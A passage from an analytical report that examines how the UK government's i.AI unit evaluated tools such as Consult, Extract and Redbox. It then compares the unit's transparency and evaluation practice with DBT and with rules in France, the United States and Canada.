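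But the reviewers were again editing Consult's suggestions, which favours Consult in the comparison. If one group accepted Consult's labels on 64 per cent of responses, the other on 69 per cent, and at least one of them on 83 per cent, then both did so on about 50 per cent (64 + 69 − 83). So roughly nine-tenths of the agreement between the two groups came from responses where both had accepted Consult's labels. When two people edit the same draft separately, each usually ends up closer to the draft than to the other person. The reviewers would agree with each other more than with Consult only if they often made the same correction independently.

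The DWP evaluation is by far the largest. It used answers to DWP's consultation on reforms to health and disability benefits. *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes two phases. In the first, two reviewers independently judged Consult's labels on 1,000 answers to each of 17 questions. In the second, one reviewer checked each of 70,738 answers. i.AI's main finding is that Consult agreed with the reviewers more closely (0.816) than they agreed with each other (0.710).

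Those two scores come from different phases, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes in between. An annex on responses from an organised campaign shows how much scores can differ between phases. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, slightly below their 0.48 with each other. In the second, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. i.AI calls the findings "sufficiently encouraging". Such a large jump probably reflects a change in the task, such as in the themes or the way reviewers worked, and makes any comparison between the two phases unreliable. A fair test would compare Consult and both reviewers on the same answers in the same phase, but i.AI's main results table doesn't include that comparison.

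Other parts of the DWP work are stronger. i.AI checked 200 more answers per question after the consultation closed, in case the later responses were different, and Consult scored 0.849. i.AI also compared scores by whether respondents said they had a disability, and found almost no difference (0.819 for those who did and 0.815 for those who didn't). Anchoring is less of a worry in this comparison because it should raise both scores by a similar amount. But the comparison covered only disability, and DSIT had flagged the risk of bias on race and gender in its transparency record.

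i.AI dealt with the "Other" problem by taking the option away from the AI. Only reviewers could mark an answer as "None of the above", and they did so for 4.5 per cent of answers, which suggests that the list of themes was much more complete than in Scotland. But when officials stop checking every answer, nobody is left to notice a missing theme in the ones they skip. The Scottish reviewers said they would like to stop checking everything, so this is a likely way for the tool to be used.

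The later evaluations added a second reviewer and partly fixed the problem of the borrowed benchmark. They did not fix the anchoring, and i.AI was still evaluating its own work. A blind test is feasible in government, since the Department for Transport used one for a similar tool.

### Extract

i.AI could test Extract against digital records that people had already made from the same planning documents. This avoids the anchoring problem. In *Extract evaluation*, i.AI estimates that 59 to 72 per cent of drafts would need only minor edits, and states plainly that the tool is not suitable for use without human review.

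The estimated success rate for mapping is 81 to 89 per cent for conservation areas, 58 to 72 per cent for tree preservation orders and 40 to 58 per cent for Article 4 directions, which remove certain rights to build without planning permission. Councils have already published most conservation areas as data, so most of the remaining work is in the two harder categories.

A draft rated "good" can still contain serious mistakes. An area must overlap the original by at least 80 per cent. In a tree order, at least 80 per cent of the trees and zones must be close to the right place. A tree counts as close if it is within ten metres, which can be enough to put a protected tree in the neighbour's garden. Council officers are supposed to catch such errors, but i.AI measured the drafts, not the records officers approved, so the evaluation doesn't show how often officers miss them.

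i.AI also ran the whole test set three times. Extract gave a good draft every time for 64 per cent of documents, a poor one every time for 22 per cent and a mixture for 14 per cent. (The accompanying text describes the mixed group as "around one in five", which doesn't match the table.) For a council this has a practical use, since it may be worth running a failed document again before correcting it by hand.

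The estimated time saving of 40 to 55 per cent rests on much weaker evidence than the accuracy figures do. i.AI watched a small number of users in test conditions and modelled the saving using assumptions, such as 40 minutes to do a typical document by hand. It cautiously assumed that a poor draft saves no time. It also assumed that documents nobody has digitised yet are no harder than the ones in the test, which may be optimistic if councils did the easy ones first. i.AI describes its confidence in the estimate as low.

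### Checking the public claims

Statements by ministers and i.AI have sometimes been less careful than the evaluations. In a press release on the Scottish result, DSIT called an F1 score of 0.76 "widely considered ‘good’". But in the evaluation, i.AI wrote that there is no set definition of a good score, and cited three websites with different thresholds, one of which was 0.8. In September 2026, i.AI's page on Consult, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, still listed the Scottish figures first, although the later evaluations were larger and better designed.

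The claims about time need the most care. According to the UK government, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for the water review in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can only have checked a sample, and the Independent Water Commission (2025) confirms that the evaluation used one. Its summary also shows that only 1,605 of the 50,114 responses came through the official online form, while more than 48,000 came through campaigns. Nearly 1,000 of the campaign responses followed a single template, and a person could have sorted these quickly.

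The transparency record describes an earlier test in which the AI took three minutes to do work that took people six hours, but the three minutes don't include checking. At the Scottish median of 23 seconds per response, reviewing 600 responses would take nearly four hours. If the six hours was one person's time for the same 600, the saving falls from over 99 per cent to about a third. Officials would save more by checking only a sample, but whether that is justified depends on how accurate Consult is without their review, which the anchored tests can't establish.

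In its summary of responses to the call for evidence on its *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* (2025), DSIT states that staff read all 800 responses in full and combined the AI tools with "extensive manual review". Consult helped them find themes sooner, but it didn't replace the reading.

The government's largest claim is that Consult could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, worth £20 million. With about 600 consultations a year, that is 125 days and £33,000 for each one. The press release gives no method, and the figure looks like the entire cost of the present process, without subtracting the cost of checking Consult's output. i.AI puts the saving from tests on 26 live consultations at just over £500,000, or about £19,000 each. At that rate, the total for all 600 would be nearer £12 million. Both totals are projections, because none of the published Consult evaluations timed a comparable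 team doing the whole job without the tool.

i.AI also cites public support for Consult. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* collected the views of 144 people in small group discussions. It is evidence about whether people accept this use of AI, and the innovation charity advises reading it alongside technical evaluations.

The claim for Minute is that it saves an hour per meeting. In June 2025 a minister promised a summary of the evidence, but i.AI had not published it by September 2026. The missing summary matters more as councils start to use Minute for records about people. In 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, criticised how public bodies evaluate AI transcription in social work, where a mistake in a case note can affect someone's care. As well as time saved, a council would need evidence of how many errors staff miss when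 they check a summary.

i.AI does not publish only good news. It put out an account of Medguard, its support tool for pharmacists, even though the tool proved unworkable. A similar account of Minute, with the number of meetings, the way staff estimated the hour and the errors they found, would let councils judge the claim for themselves.

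## How other government AI teams compare

The closest comparison for i.AI is the UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT), which filed a transparency record for its own version of Redbox. Two departments have therefore answered the same questions about versions of the same original software. DBT has since become the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The same changes moved GDS to the expanded culture department and the brief for AI adoption in the public sector to the Cabinet Office, and i.AI's work would fit in either department.

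### One tool, two transparency records

| | DSIT's record | DBT's record |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 28 April 2025 | 16 October 2025 |
| Users in February 2025 | 2,000, growing by about 150 a week | About 200 in a trial, around 50 of them active each day |
| Outside suppliers | None | 6point6/Accenture and Hays |
| Part in decisions | None | May influence them |
| Models | A choice from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Claude 3 Sonnet, from Anthropic |
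| Performance | Passed i.AI's testing | Anthropic's test scores, a search threshold, user feedback |
| Stored conversations | Kept for 30 days, with no access for anyone | Copies in an internal store, with access on request |

Neither department probably had to file a transparency record for an internal chatbot, but they disagree about whether Redbox affects decisions, the fact that matters most for whether a record is required. DSIT states that Redbox has no part in any decision-making process. Department for Business and Trade (DBT) officials write that its answers may "influence and shape" decisions, because staff use it to gather and analyse information beforehand. DBT's account is more realistic, and it puts the department's version of Redbox closer to the point where a record becomes compulsory.

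DBT is also more open about its contractors. It names the firms, says that 6point6 contractors made up less than half of the development team, and gives their contract type and security clearance. But it omits Anthropic from the supplier field, just as DSIT omitted the companies behind its models.

DBT discloses more about privacy than DSIT does. It keeps a copy of every conversation, and the product team, data scientists, evaluators and some senior leaders can apply to see the copies if they have a valid reason. It acknowledges that a user's questions over time could identify them. This sounds worse for users than DSIT's promise that nobody can look, but DBT's account is easy to follow, while DSIT's promise is hard to reconcile with the rest of its record. DBT doesn't say how long it keeps the copies.

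DBT's performance entry looks much fuller than DSIT's, though part of it is padding. It quotes Claude's scores on standard tests, such as 92.3 per cent on school mathematics and 40.5 to 55.1 per cent on harder problems. These scores come from Anthropic and cover the model alone, so they give almost no indication of whether Redbox can summarise a trade agreement.

DBT's search threshold is more useful. Redbox cuts each document into pieces and turns every piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction (cosine similarity):

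similarity = (question · piece) ÷ (length of question × length of piece)

The dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results, and "length" is the size of each list as a vector, not its word count. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. DBT set the minimum at 0.65 after testing, to keep irrelevant passages out of the answers. A high minimum can also exclude a relevant passage that uses different words, and DBT gives no figure for either mistake. The record links to DBT's public repository, so an outsider can look for the number in the code and try another. They can't do this with DSIT's "passed testing", which includes no value to try.

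DBT's record was already out of date when it came out in October 2025. It still described a trial that would end on 31 March 2025, and the usage figures were eight months old. The field on whether the data is complete and representative is blank. The link about the model's design leads to an announcement of a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. i.AI's Consult record was also out of date when it came out, so the delay between drafting and publication is probably a weakness of the system and not of i.AI alone.

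### What each department published about whether Redbox worked

DBT published its evaluation plan before it had results. Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues (2025) describe two phases in *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*. In the first, most Redbox users would answer a survey before and after getting the tool, and keep a diary of their work for a week. The second would compare Redbox with Microsoft's Copilot, using a sample of staff who had both. Using the same staff is sensible, because otherwise a difference in results might only reflect a difference in jobs. The team also planned to assess which tool was better value for money.

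The weak point is that the Redbox evidence would come almost entirely from users' own reports. DBT planned to watch people do the same task with and without Copilot to check the time savings they reported, but its plan for Redbox had no such check.

Results from the Redbox evaluation do not appear to be public. DBT did publish an account of an earlier three-month trial, but it isn't an evaluation. In it, Laing quotes favourable comments from a group of 15 participants. One policy adviser was pleased that Redbox found valid themes they might have overlooked, although it missed the theme they were looking for.

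i.AI did no better. DSIT's record mentions a programme to evaluate Redbox and Copilot together, but none of the evaluations on i.AI's website covers Redbox. So both departments planned to compare the tool with its commercial rival, and the public has seen neither comparison. This is a real loss. i.AI closed its version and DBT kept its own. Either decision may have been right, but outsiders can't see the evidence for them.

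DBT did publish the Copilot half of its work, the best example of openness in the comparison. The department gave Copilot licences to 1,000 staff for three months from October 2024 (Thomas and Woolgar, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, 2025). The full report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025), has a methodology chapter of about eight pages. It came out on 28 August 2025 (Department for Business and Trade, *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot*, 2025).

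Copilot users in the trial saved a little time on most tasks, and the most on writing, but scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot than without it. Civil Service World reported in *Copilot* (2025) that DBT found no evidence that the time saved had improved productivity. This is not the same as finding that productivity stayed flat. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that 72 per cent of users were satisfied or highly satisfied. It adds that DBT was still analysing the return on investment and the environmental effects, so the planned cost-benefit analysis was not finished.

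i.AI's evaluations of Consult and Extract mostly ask whether the output is accurate and how much time staff might save. DBT went on to ask whether the saved time led to anything, which is closer to what a taxpayer would want to know. On the other hand, Copilot is Microsoft's product, and a department has less to lose from a lukewarm report on something it rents. An equally frank report on Redbox would have been a harder test.

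The Department for Business and Trade's *10 things we learned running rapid AI experiments* (2026) reports that in some experiments staff could not easily tell whether a bad answer came from the model or from gaps and outdated material in the source documents. DBT's remedy was to tidy up the sources and test on realistic, current data. Other departments with messy guidance pages will have the same difficulty, so an accuracy score for a document search tool is hard to interpret without knowing how the testers dealt with it.

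### Rules in France, the United States and Canada

Other governments published information about their algorithms before the UK did. When the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) launched the ATRS, it cited AI registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki and guidance in France and the Netherlands on what to publish (*What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard*, 2021).

i.AI has exchanged ideas with France more than with any other country. *Insights* has a post from May 2025 about an event with ALLiaNCE, the AI incubator of France's digital directorate, and another from May 2026 about two days with a French team called IA dans l'État ("AI in the state"). French openness about code and algorithms is partly a legal requirement under the Digital Republic Act of 2016. Under the Act, source code is an administrative document that people can request, subject to exceptions such as security. Public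 bodies with at least 50 staff must also publish the rules of the main algorithms they use in decisions about individuals.

The French duty covers a narrower range of tools than the ATRS but a wider range of public bodies. Consult sorts opinions and does not decide anything about the people who sent them, so the French publication rule probably would not cover it, though the ATRS does. The French rule applies to local authorities, whereas the ATRS duty does not cover the English councils that use Extract.

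In the United States, federal agencies' main transparency duty is to keep an inventory of their AI uses, as required by the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, requires them to update the inventory at least once a year and post a public version. These rules apply to the General Services Administration (GSA), which supplies shared technology to other agencies and is the nearest US counterpart to i.AI's parent body. The inventories include internal tools, so a US equivalent of Redbox would have to be listed. The SHARE IT Act of 2024 also requires agencies to share custom-built software with each other, which may save money but doesn't give the public any code to inspect.

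Canada requires more disclosure for higher-risk systems. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before it uses a system to make or support decisions about people or businesses. The assessment is a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and the department must publish the result. For higher-risk systems, experts must also review the system, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary of it. Neither the ATRS nor i.AI's evaluation policy requires anything similar. In November 2025, the Canadian government also opened a public register of its AI systems, with about 400 entries. Consult would probably not need an impact assessment in Canada, for the same reason that the French rule would not apply to it, but it would belong in the register.

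None of these duties guarantees compliance, and the ATRS went for years with very few records. They differ in who can remove them. A UK minister could drop the ATRS or the open code default without asking Parliament. The Canadian directive is also government policy, but removing the French publication rule or the basic American inventory duty would require a change in the law.

### What reviewers abroad made of the UK standard

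The ATRS has had an international review, but the conclusions are hard to access. In 2024 the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, ran a project on algorithmic transparency with case studies from Chile, the European Union and the UK. CEIMIA, an AI research centre in Montreal, supported the project. CEIMIA's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* lists three reports from it, including one with general recommendations to governments.

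DSIT then partnered with CEIMIA in 2025 to review the ATRS, refine its template and write practical guidance for public bodies. Some of the expert advisers had worked on the GPAI project. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, the UK government is considering the experts' recommendations for a future version, but the article doesn't list them and their text does not seem to be public. CEIMIA wasn't fully independent, since the partnership also covered a plan to raise awareness of the work.

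Estonia's pilot of the ATRS provides some evidence that the template can be used outside the UK, though for now it is better evidence of interest in the standard than of its quality. The Estonian government translated the standard and piloted it under a technology partnership with the UK. The article credits the pilot with insights into using the standard in another country but gives no results, such as how many records the Estonians completed or which fields they found difficult.

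The Open Government Partnership, an international scheme in which governments make commitments and independent reviewers check them, gave a less favourable assessment. The UK had included algorithmic transparency in its plan for 2021 to 2023. The partnership's *Algorithmic transparency and accountability* rates the commitment as complete but with "No Notable Results". Part of the work was to map the legal requirements for appeals against decisions made with the help of algorithms. Officials concluded that adding appeal mechanisms would be inappropriate while the ATRS was still a pilot.

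The review dates from before the ATRS became compulsory, so its remark about results is partly out of date. Its point about appeals is less dated, because although the template has a field for appeals, public bodies can only use it to describe routes that already exist. In their Redbox records, DSIT and DBT both used the field to explain how officials could rate or report a bad answer. This is reasonable for an internal assistant, but it doesn't help a member of the public whose case an official has summarised with Redbox.

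### The International Growth Centre's playbook

In September 2026 the International Growth Centre (IGC), a research centre that advises governments on economic policy, published a draft playbook online on how the UK built i.AI and what other governments could learn from it. Alex de Ville wrote it with four others, and at least two of the five had held senior jobs at i.AI, so it is not an outside assessment. Alex Jones was i.AI's interim director before joining Public Digital, a consultancy that advises governments on AI, according to the firm's *Former government AI leader joins PD as Senior Director* (2026). Liam Wilkinson was i.AI's head of AI incubation, according to the California Department of Technology's *The United Kingdom is Building AI for the Public Good* (2026).

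A third co-author, Shahrukh Wani, comes from the IGC and helped lead its Zambia office, according to the IGC's profile *Shahrukh Wani*. It is unclear whether de Ville or the fifth author, Sharif Kazemi, has any ties to i.AI.

*How to build an AI team in government* (Wani, 2026) picks out five lessons from the draft, on hiring and paying technical staff well, mixing risky projects with safer ones, fixing poor data, learning by building, and the state's ability to do hard things. Wani doesn't mention open code, transparency records or published evaluations. The omission is surprising, even in one author's highlights, because i.AI's code and evaluation methods are the easiest things for another government to copy. Wani credits i.AI with "great results" and links to i.AI's own website.

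The first lesson has some bearing on openness, because a department whose own staff write its software will usually own the code and can publish it without negotiating with a supplier. By Wani's rough estimate, an i.AI engineer also costs the government less, at £163,000 to £178,000 a year against £198,000 to £308,000 for a consultant from a big firm.

Wilkinson has been more direct about sharing. In a November 2025 talk, Wilkinson invited Californian state employees to "steal our code with pride". The talk covered Parlex, Extract and the AI Knowledge Hub, a catalogue of AI uses, prompts and open code. Consult or Lex would have suited the invitation better than Parlex or Extract, because Extract's code was closed and i.AI's website still had no link to the code of Parlex itself eight months later.

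### The three questions side by side

For France, the United States and Canada, the table gives national rules, not the practice of any one team.

| | Is the code public and reusable? | Is there a public record of each tool? | Are evaluations public, with methods and bad news? |
|---|---|---|---|
| i.AI | Mostly, often under the MIT licence; Extract due to open by the end of 2026 | For Redbox, Consult and Parlex at least | Five, with methods and some unfavourable results; none found for Redbox |
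| DBT | Yes for its version of Redbox | Yes for Redbox | Yes for Copilot; no results found for Redbox |
| France | People can request source code, with exceptions | Public bodies must publish the rules of the main algorithms behind individual decisions | Not assessed |
| United States | Agencies must share custom code with each other, not the public | Agencies must post a yearly inventory | Not assessed |
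| Canada | Not assessed | National register, plus impact assessments for systems used in decisions | Departments must publish expert reviews, or summaries, for higher-risk systems |
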